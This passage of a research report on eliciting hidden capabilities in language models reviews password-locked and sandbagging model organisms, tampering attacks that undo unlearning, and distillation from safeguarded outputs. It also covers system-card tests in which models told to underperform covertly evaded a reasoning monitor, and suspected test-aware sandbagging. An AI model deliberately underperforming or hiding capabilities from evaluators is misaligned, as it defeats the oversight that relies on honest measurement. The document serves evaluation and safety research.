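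In a toy experiment with very small models, those that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that acquired it through fine-tuning. All of them eventually unlocked. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a 2026 finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erases most of the behaviours that researchers train into model organisms. If the hiding is that fragile, an elicitation method may succeed without being especially good.

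Le and colleagues used RL to train a small model to answer wrongly whenever the context suggested a test. They varied the wording of this cue so the model couldn't rely on one particular phrase. Their technique still recovered about 99% of the hidden performance, so its success doesn't depend on an explicit password. But the technique changes the model's internals, and each way of hiding the capability needed a different setting for that change. A setting found on school science questions could also unlock hazardous knowledge behind the same type of lock, but a setting that worked on prompted sandbagging didn't work on password-locked models. An evaluator who didn't know how a model came to underperform wouldn't know which setting to use.

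A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be easier to catch than Cedar if it had to write out its reasoning. But it might behave well during training and sandbag again afterwards, which the locked models had no reason to do. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that RL-based elicitation failed on models trained to resist it, though SFT recovered the capability.

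None of these experiments shows how common hidden capabilities are in released models. Most measure only how well a method recovers skills that the model could already show with the right prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues say that password-locked models may therefore be a poor guide to harms that become possible through tools or further training. A method could recover every hidden point from a locked copy of Heron and still miss a capability that appears only when a customer combines new training with a new scaffold.

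Failures are easier to interpret. If an evaluator's usual method can't recover a capability that the company has hidden in a copy of Heron, the company has good reason to distrust a low score from that method on the real model.

### Unlearned models

Unlearning gives researchers a more practical version of the same experiment. The original model's score is the known reference, but there is no password to reveal how much of the capability remains after unlearning.

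Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to remove potentially dangerous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one model released by another group, for a total of 65 models. They tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five were input attacks, which change only the prompt. The other six were tampering attacks, which alter the model by fine-tuning it, pruning its weights, or disturbing its internal computations.

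The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. These are the results for four of the unlearning methods, using the best checkpoint from each:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
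| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting had the best overall balance between forgetting biology and keeping other abilities. An evaluator who used only prompts would have measured 28% and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score back to 66%, close to the original score.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted much better, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But TAR had also badly damaged the model's fluency, so its resistance was of little practical use. For every method that kept the model useful, the strongest attack reversed more than 30 points of the apparent forgetting.

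A model that recovers biology knowledge after one update did not always still have it in the weights, even though one update seems too little to teach biology. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs examples in which a model recovers after one step even though the relevant information had been completely absent. It also finds that training order can change how recovery goes when the amount of information is the same. Recovering the knowledge takes little training whether or not it was still in the weights.

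Later results give little reason to think better unlearning has solved the problem. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods and found that none prevented a model from relearning the material if the attacker tried enough learning rates (the learning rate controls the size of each update). A tester who tried only one could easily have reported that a method worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best available defences within dozens of steps.

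### Using one kind of attack to predict another

Tampering with weights is a concern for models whose weights are published. Che and colleagues argue that it is also useful for testing a closed model, which users can only prompt. The developer can't try every prompt that someone might think of after release, but it can alter its own copy of the weights. If the results of tampering predict how well unfamiliar prompts will work, the developer can learn something about attacks that nobody has invented yet.

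In experiments by Che and colleagues, milder kinds of tampering, such as pruning or fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to succeed on the same models as input attacks did, so they could help a developer decide which of several unlearned versions of a model is most vulnerable. Che and colleagues also used the results of four other attacks to predict how well the strongest input attack would work on each model. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when the four attacks excluded tampering and 0.83 when they could include it.

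Fine-tuning on biology was less useful for ranking the models, but it gave a cautious estimate of how much capability prompts could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five input attacks. Suppose prompts raise the biology score of an unlearned Heron from 26% to 30%, and a short fine-tuning run raises it to 60%. The company could then plan for a future prompt that raises the score to between 30% and 60%, instead of assuming that 30% is the limit.

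A private input attack from AISI was a stricter test because the defending researchers had no access to it. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning still helped predict the attack's success, though the correlations were weaker. Fine-tuning on biology matched or beat the attack on 60 of the 65 models. On the other five, this supposedly cautious estimate was too low, so a developer can't treat it as a guaranteed upper bound.

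The prediction may work partly because different attacks exploit related weaknesses. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success. But the 65 models amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests because they all started from one Llama model, and most were successive checkpoints of the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models with different safety training. Fine-tuning again tended to be stronger than prompting, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

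The prediction also covers only a narrow kind of use, because every attack aimed to raise a model's score on short questions and none gave the model tools or a long task. A fine-tuning test may therefore be a reasonable guide to what Heron could do with a clever prompt, but a poor guide to what it could do with the same prompt inside a powerful scaffold.

### Combining two models

Every capability discussed so far came from the model being tested. A person can also train one model on another's answers, and both developers' tests may miss the result. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin et al., 2026) tested whether harmless answers from a safeguarded model could make an open model better at harmful tasks, using eight tasks about chemical weapons. The open models no longer refused requests, but they were much less capable than the safeguarded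 model would have been without its safeguards.

The recovered gap means something different here, because the full score belongs to a second, stronger model and nobody knows whether the first model had the capability all along. After fine-tuning on harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B closed 38.8% of the gap between its own score and Claude's unrestricted score. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B closed 24.7%.

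Training an open model on its own answers or on chemistry textbooks improved it slightly or made it worse, so the stronger model's answers seem to have mattered. Similar-looking answers from less closely related subjects helped much less, so copying the style wasn't enough. The safeguards reduced the benefit. In a separate comparison, harmless answers closed 33.7% of the gap, while answers that the safeguards would normally have blocked closed 50.9%.

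These percentages come from another AI model that compared the written answers part by part. Its preferences matched those of human experts 88% of the time, but it caught only about half of the errors that Kaunismaa and colleagues had planted in good answers. A scoring method based on technical keywords put the recovered gap for the larger Llama at 61.5% instead of 38.8%, but it caught only about a tenth of the planted errors, so the lower figure is more credible. Neither score measures whether someone could carry out the instructions.

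The developers of both models could have run sensible tests and missed this. The safeguarded model would have refused the harmful tasks, and the open model would have done them badly. Checking the training data for harmful answers would also have found none. To find the effect in advance, a developer would need to fine-tune an open model on its own model's harmless answers and then test the open model for the dangerous capability.

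Such a test would also need repeating as other companies release new models. Llama 3.3 70B's reachable set grew after its release because a different company published a better model. When Kaunismaa and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 4 Opus as the source of the harmless answers, Llama 3.3 70B closed 71.1% of the original gap.

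## What developers and outside evaluators test, and when

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that reports their test results. These results often come from several versions of the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested snapshots (its word for checkpoints) from various points in training. Some had been through broad safety training, some were helpful-only, and one was the release candidate.

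Later tests used a similar mixture:

| Model | Version the testers used | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Helpful-only and fully trained | Running an influence campaign |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Helpful-only | Running an influence campaign |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Safeguards switched off | Finding known software vulnerabilities |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | An early version, better than the released one at AI research | METR's tests before release |
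| GPT-6 Astra | A version that refuses, with refusals counted as correct answers | Biology and chemistry |

Every version in the table either comes from the developer's own pipeline or differs from those that do mainly in refusing or blocking less. The table includes no model whose post-training steps ran in a different order, and no model that a customer had trained further.

If a developer tests several versions, it also has to decide which score to use. Suppose Heron's helpful-only version scores 40% on a dangerous task and the release candidate scores 10%. The 40% score is a safer basis for a release decision than the 10% score or the 25% average, which describes neither version.

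Pooling snapshots can also hide a behaviour when testers review transcripts. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic checked its dangerous-capability tests of the model for refusals and sandbagging by having another Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts, drawn at random from four snapshots. Two snapshots were partly trained, one was final and one was helpful-only. If each snapshot supplied 250 transcripts and the final one sandbagged in 1% of its runs, the sample would have about an 8% chance of missing the final snapshot's sandbagging. If all 1,000 transcripts had come from the final snapshot, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

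### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it also used in its token-budget study. One checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one did so in 6 of 10.

The newer checkpoint may well be better, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to be sure. If both had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the second.

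Even if the doubling is real, a small change in the model could have produced it. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate on each step would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%. On a test of 100 single-step questions, that is a difference of about two questions, which most testers would put down to chance. An early test made up of short questions could therefore miss a change that matters a great deal in a long attack.

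The two results are a good reason not to reuse an old score for a new checkpoint with the same name. A developer with a limit of 50% success on this attack would have cleared the first checkpoint and stopped the second. A rule that the model must never finish the attack would have stopped both, but only if the testers made enough attempts. If the true success rate were 30%, two attempts would both fail about half the time.

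They provide much less evidence about combinations of steps. Both checkpoints came from Anthropic, and the two totals don't show which training made the difference, if any did. The comparison also doesn't test the same steps in two orders, or a model with and without someone else's fine-tuning. It adds to coverage mainly by testing each checkpoint on a long task with tools, which a question bank leaves out.

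### What to do about refusals

The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use a cheaper method than a helpful-only version. OpenAI detected the refusals and counted them as correct answers, which gives an upper limit on how much the refusals could be hiding. Here are the results of three tests, with the scores that OpenAI treats as a warning level:

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Warning level |
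|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting faulty lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |

The third test is the only one where refusals change the outcome. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, refused or sidestepped 16, and got 6 wrong. The adjusted score is probably closer to Astra's true ability. Astra was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered, and at the same rate on the other 16, it would score about 86% overall. It would fall below the warning level only if those 16 questions were much harder for it.

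The method becomes less useful the more a model refuses, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to its safety training. A higher adjusted score from one model to the next therefore doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. The method is also hard to apply to long tasks. If a model stops after step 9 of a 32-step attack, nobody knows whether it could have done the other 23.

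A helpful-only version avoids these problems, but it can still underperform deliberately. In AISI's blind test, the sandbagging models stopped refusing after helpful-only training but still scored badly.

### How much elicitation the tests include

OpenAI writes that it tried several elicitation methods on Astra, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It calls the results a lower bound and says that further prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new interactions and other scaffolds might have brought out more capability. Someone outside the company could add much the same steps. OpenAI is candid about these limits, but it gives no amounts of effort, so its account doesn't help anyone estimate the elicitation gap.

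OpenAI also checked whether it would notice if Astra deliberately underperformed. It told Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to do so on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Both models' scores fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second program checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they were underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the program caught nearly all of Sol's deliberately wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In a similar test with programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

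Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms in ordinary tests. But it undermines the argument that testers would have seen signs of sandbagging. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. That strengthens the case, made after AISI's blind test, for fine-tuning on correct answers whether or not anyone has detected sandbagging.

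Weak results can also come from the product around the model. In one biology exercise, teams of experts had 16 hours to produce a report with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But the teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic thought might come from the product and its tools. Under METR's procedure for sorting failures, testers would fix problems like these before trusting a low score. Otherwise the score could understate what someone with a better interface would get from the same weights.

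### Results before and after safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has stricter filters for biology and cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), older models answer the requests these filters block, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. Someone who tests Fable on hacking tasks may therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 part of the time.

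Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer can get, while testing it with them off is a better guide to what someone could do after getting round the filters or stealing the weights. Such a person could then take further steps, though. Anthropic reported both kinds of result when it tested whether Opus 5 could run influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of running one by itself, and the fully trained version refused. The refusal alone would not have shown whether the model lacked the ability. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for the same reason.

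Tests run without safeguards can also overstate what customers will get from a model. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, fairly close to the 89.6% that Mythos 5.2 found. Customers shouldn't expect that rate from the ordinary Opus 5.5, but a government worried about theft of the weights should plan for at least that much.

Results with safeguards on also go out of date sooner. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust, and many of the requests that now get through may be harmless ones the old filters blocked by mistake. Testers would still have to remeasure what a determined user can get past the new filters.

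Access rules can change just as fast. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, OpenAI at first limited its most capable hacking model to vetted security teams. Two weeks later, in November 2026, it put models with comparable capabilities on general sale, but kept the versions with fewer cybersecurity refusals for a smaller approved group. A company that had tested only what unvetted customers could reach would have needed new results within those two weeks. Tests run with the safeguards off would have remained valid as long as the weights stayed the same.

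But publishing only those results would make Fable and Mythos look equally dangerous, even if the filters work. If developers report both scores, readers can see how much of the safety depends on the filters.

### When developers test again

Models keep changing after their system cards appear. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several updates and addenda from autumn 2026, including an October update to two smaller GPT-6 models. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents are a new step even if Astra's weights stay the same.

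Developers don't always repeat their tests for such a step. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 Thinking Pro, which uses the same model as GPT-5 Thinking but runs more computation in parallel. OpenAI treated the ordinary version's safety results as strong proxies and did not rerun the tests. That may have been reasonable for many tests, but how good a proxy the old results are depends on the task. In AISI's token-budget study, parallel runs helped a lot on one benchmark and hardly at all on another.

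Companies' safety frameworks describe when and how thoroughly they will test their models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that tests should approximate what the relevant attacker could get from the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The framework also calls for a new assessment when a change in access, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights, means the old one no longer applies.

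Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used numerical thresholds to decide when to test again. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would repeat a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Version 3, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular reports about overall risk. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version relies on an alert threshold meant to give a warning before the model reaches a dangerous level. It also has testers add scaffolding, so that the results cover systems people are likely to build.

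The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, takes a similar approach. Its 2025 text calls for methods for eliciting a model's capabilities that are at least state of the art and match what people who might misuse the model could realistically do. Developers also have to define in advance the points in a model's life at which they will run lighter tests.

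OpenAI and the EU code tie the effort to a particular attacker, which is close to asking for that attacker's reachable set. The triggers for new tests are harder to get right. A rule based on training compute would never trigger a new test after quantisation, even though quantisation can undo unlearning. A six-month rule would catch a series of small improvements, but perhaps five months after someone had combined the first two. Under these provisions, developers mostly have to put more effort into testing their own model. Apart from the version without refusals, no one has to build a model with a different combination of steps.

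Revising a framework can also change what a test result means. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the threshold had covered any model that significantly helps attackers, but now requires a model that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". Thezvi considers this a weakening. A result from earlier in the year could now count as passing without any change to the model or the test.

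Even well-written rules may leave a lot to the company's judgement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, which would include those from an unexpected combination of post-training steps. Many of the important commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". The scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do, and they predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues found that a company could reach 54% just by adopting the best practice already in use elsewhere, so impossible standards don't fully explain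 the low scores.

OpenAI has also moved some testing earlier. New Astra-class models must pass alignment tests before they become widely available to its staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers safeguards from research to release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, the company now wants a safety case (a reasoned argument backed by evidence) throughout training. These measures mainly concern how a model tends to behave, but they could help with capability testing if each safety case had to name the checkpoint it covers.

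More testing can also change the conclusion. In August 2026 OpenAI thought Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company decided Astra did reach that level after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for a checkpoint, access to it and time to test it. AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. The version METR received was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so METR's test of that skill was more cautious than a test of the released model would have been. The same may not be true for hacking or biology. METR's test also doesn't show why the released model is weaker. If later training only suppressed the skill, more training might bring it back.

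METR had also just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. That estimate concerned yet another internal model. Thezvi considers the two models reasonably close and argues that Anthropic could not then confidently place Mythos 5.2 below its threshold for AI research. That argument depends on how close the models are.

Limited access can prevent evaluators from running some kinds of test. When AISI studied whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning, it didn't complete the agentic tests and was short of time for the others. Evaluators who use the ordinary interface see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and on long simulated hacking runs up to 80% of these summaries were missing. Outside evaluators who have only a chat interface are also likely to miss some hidden capabilities, much as the blue team missed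 Cedar until it could fine-tune the models.

Evaluators with good access to a model can still disagree about it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the new version of Astra did slightly worse than the old one on the basic biology tests and slightly better on the advanced ones. Two outside companies also tested the model. Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio found improvements on some tests and declines on others. Two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

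Thezvi suspects that Astra recognised some of the tests and underperformed. That is possible, since the new version showed more signs of knowing when someone was testing it. But the evaluators also used different tests, and the model may have become better at some kinds of biology and worse at others. Running Sequitur's test again with OpenAI's set-up, and OpenAI's test with Sequitur's set-up, would help separate these explanations.

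OpenAI also changed the conditions under which GPT-6.2 refuses high-risk requests, because it had found the model easier to trick than before. Results from before and after the change therefore come from slightly different systems, so an outside evaluator needs to know which one it received.

In November 2026 OpenAI started a pilot that gives outside evaluators closer access. Four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure site, conversations with employees, and rules for publication and disputes. If the pilot also let the groups start from early checkpoints, they could test pipelines with a step left out.

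### What academic papers leave out

Academic papers give even less detail about which system the researchers tested. *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the tests took place. Among those on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether the model had its reasoning mode on. In the abstracts, the share was 2.2%. About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

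The median paper also tested a model about 10 points behind the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's index of general capability, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the audit had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points. The estimated dates may inflate the 10-point figure, or researchers who report dates may also choose newer models.

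When a paper leaves out elicitation details, readers can't tell whether a model failed after serious elicitation or on the first prompt. The researchers may have tested it well, with ten prompts and two scaffolds, and not reported it. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers the model version and the settings. AISI's checklist, mentioned earlier, is for people planning and running elicitation experiments.

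*Frontier Lag* also shows how small shortfalls can compound. If each of nine test settings leaves a model 5% short of its best performance, and the shortfalls multiply, the test captures only 63% of what the model can do. At 10% each, it captures 39%. This calculation assumes that the settings don't affect each other. In practice they interact, and one can make up for another, so evaluators can measure the combined shortfall only by testing the settings together.

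## What a negative result can support

Developers often justify a release by showing that the model fails at dangerous tasks. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. The argument has to establish that the model can't do these tasks, and researchers disagree about how strongly its failures in testing support that conclusion.

### The argument that tests set no upper bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, published in December 2024, argues that tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a capability as well as possible. A model that fails a test could pass it after further training, with a better scaffold, or through a new way of interacting with it.

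The paper's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a set of hacking tasks called CyberSecEval 2. Some of these tasks involve buffer overflows, bugs that let a program write past the end of a block of memory. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them in the first test. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. These results are from 2024 and don't show what models can do now, but they show how wrong a first test can be. According to Shah and colleagues, the gains came from tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. The first result therefore failed as an upper bound when several techniques were combined, though neither source gives the effect of each technique alone.

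A model can also learn from the text in its context during a task. If Heron can do most parts of an attack and narrowly fails the rest, it might learn the missing skills partway through, and testers would find it hard to predict whether it could.

A negative result is still some evidence that a capability is absent. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Heron has a dangerous capability. If its testers would find the capability nine times in ten when it is present, their failure to find it lowers the chance to about 2%. If they would find it only three times in ten, the chance falls to about 15%. But nobody knows how often testers would find a capability that needs an unusual combination of steps.

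Experts broadly accept that today's tests are inadequate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that they are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". "Not yet" implies that better tests might be sufficient, whereas the December 2024 paper holds that more thorough testing can't remove the limit as long as evaluators judge models only by their behaviour.

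*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the stricter view. As an analogy, suppose an examiner who can't tell red from green asks people to sort coloured balls. Someone with full colour vision can sort them exactly as the examiner would, without revealing that they see more. Someone who can't tell blue from yellow, which the examiner can, will eventually make a mistake that the examiner notices. Similarly, a model that passes when its evaluator tests every case must draw at least the distinctions the evaluator draws, but it may also draw finer ones without the evaluator finding out.

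Mahran concludes that a safety argument based only on behaviour requires the assumption that the model cooperates. The proof allows any reply that depends only on what the model can distinguish, even if a real model couldn't work out that reply, so real models may be easier to catch. The proof also concerns concealment that survives elicitation, so fine-tuning might still remove the concealment, as a single demonstration did in AISI's blind test. Mahran treats a fine-tuned model as a different agent, so even a perfect result for one checkpoint would not carry over to the next.

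### Bounding an attacker instead of the model

A release decision may not need a limit on everything a model could ever do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that should give an upper bound on how dangerously particular models could perform in a particular deployment. To get this bound, the developer replaces each untrusted person with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in who is at least as dangerous. If the stand-in can't cause harm with the model, the person they replace presumably can't either.

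For example, a developer worried about lone terrorists might hire a red team of 100 full-time contractors. Redwood Research argues that the team would probably outnumber the lone terrorists, and that each contractor would probably be more skilled than a lone terrorist. If someone publishes a better scaffold, both the contractors and the terrorists can read about it.

The two positions are closer than they seem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* also accepts that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that people can elicit, provided that evaluators are better at eliciting them than attackers are. According to the paper, they probably are not at present, particularly when the attacker is a government with large resources and specialised expertise. The two positions disagree more sharply about AI systems that act on their own,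 because such systems might use abilities that no evaluator found.

The bound holds only if the red team is more capable than the people it stands in for and the deployment stays fixed. Real deployments change, so Redwood Research suggests treating a deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result.

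A red team can have more labour and skill than every attacker and still miss a combination that one of them tries. If its members test new training and new scaffolds on separate copies of Heron, their skill doesn't protect against a less skilled attacker who uses both on one copy. The team also needs every kind of access the attacker has, so a team limited to prompts can't stand in for a customer who can fine-tune.

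Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind aim for roughly as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would carry out. They think more effort than that, adjusted for quality, is probably too conservative and a poor use of time. Elicitation can always be improved further, so they see no clear place to stop, and they call the right amount of effort an open question. They set a stricter standard for red-teaming safeguards, but it doesn't help if a company has no safeguards because it concluded from a capability test that they were unnecessary.

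Regulators have adopted part of the bounding idea. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires elicitation to match both the model's expected use and potential misusers. But developers may list their methods without making that comparison. One safety framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 50% on that criterion because it mentions prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools but doesn't relate them to what an attacker would do.

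### What unforeseen inputs might unlock

A model can also be dangerous without anyone trying to make it so. Some ordinary input after release might bring out a capability that it didn't show in testing, perhaps because it had been sandbagging. Redwood Research calls the attempt to set an upper limit on this danger generalization-bounding elicitation, as distinct from human-bounding elicitation. Evaluators use a stand-in model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might. A larger red team doesn't resolve the uncertainty about how the model generalises.

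A developer might prompt a helpful-only model and treat its best score as the limit of what the model can do. To justify this, the developer has to list the ways the model might underperform and show that helpful-only training removes most of them. Reluctance to cause harm probably appears throughout that training, which is therefore likely to remove it. A model that sandbagged only on a few important tests could still do so after the training, and the developer would need a separate argument that this is unlikely.

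Fine-tuning on the dangerous task gives a stronger argument, but it depends on two conditions. A model that would underperform on the test must also underperform on the training examples, and training must penalise the underperformance enough to remove it. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, training will not correct the sandbagging. Similarly, in AISI's blind test, Oak's hacking score barely changed after training on other subjects.

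The training examples may also teach the wrong method. Models sometimes do best with strategies that no person would use, so training them to imitate human experts can lower their scores. For reasons like these, Redwood Research considers how well elicitation works "a messy empirical question".

A customer's fine-tuning can change how the model responds to ordinary inputs, so the company would have to repeat this argument for copies of Heron that it has fine-tuned as its customers are likely to, rather than rely on the version it tested before release.

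### Why the reply weakens for open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has to bound what anyone could ever achieve by improving the model. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer also can't withdraw the model if a later test goes badly.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. It was written by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights. It describes how a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download and run. To bound what ordinary users can get, a red team therefore has to match the best team willing to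 share its work, not just be stronger than any ordinary user.

Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers evaluate a range of possible later versions. Their list of changes to test includes fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation, distillation and merging with other models. They say simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests, but it still tests only the changes the developer chose to try. The developer also has to decide which of the listed changes to combine.

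OpenAI made a serious attempt to establish such a bound before it released gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong RL infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they applied OpenAI's own RL methods to a near-final checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model.

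For biology, a single RL run combined training the model to stop refusing, to use a web browser and to answer questions in the field. The resulting model was compared with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of four in-house tests, lower on the other three, and roughly the same on outside tests from SecureBio.

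They trained the model for hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find hidden text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. No version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. They then tried SFT, repeated attempts, and a scaffold that chose among several possible actions at each step. None of these methods added more than four points.

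This result is good evidence about the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined, at that time. They acknowledge that more training data, better scaffolds or several models working together might have raised the scores. They didn't try restoring the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining, but they compared gpt-oss with another OpenAI model that had been trained on more biology and found similar scores. This suggests that restoring the text might not help much.

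Small gains from separate hacking methods don't rule out a larger gain from using them together. Also, no one in 2025 could have trained gpt-oss on the answers of a model released the following year. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that switching to a newer source of training answers made an open model considerably better at harmful chemistry tasks.

### Where two safety cases assume that combinations don't matter

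A safety case sets out a full argument, which makes it easier to find the step where untested combinations drop out of view. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. In their worked example, the model must not raise someone with general technical skills to the level of a beginner in cybersecurity. The developer tests this with capture-the-flag challenges and then has to show that it elicited enough:

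| Claim | Support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| C7.1: The model scored below the danger level | Test results and independent review | Testers ran or read the test wrongly |
| C7.x: Testers did not under-elicit | The three claims below | Any of those claims is false |
| C8.1: Testers put in enough effort | Guidelines, audits, monitoring of public agent results, fine-tuning | Others keep their improvements secret, or have better training data |
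| C8.2: The model was not sandbagging | Fine-tuning, and trends across earlier models | Fine-tuning doesn't bring out the ability, or the model suddenly becomes able to resist it |
| C8.x: Under-elicitation has no other source | None; the template assumes it | Another source exists |

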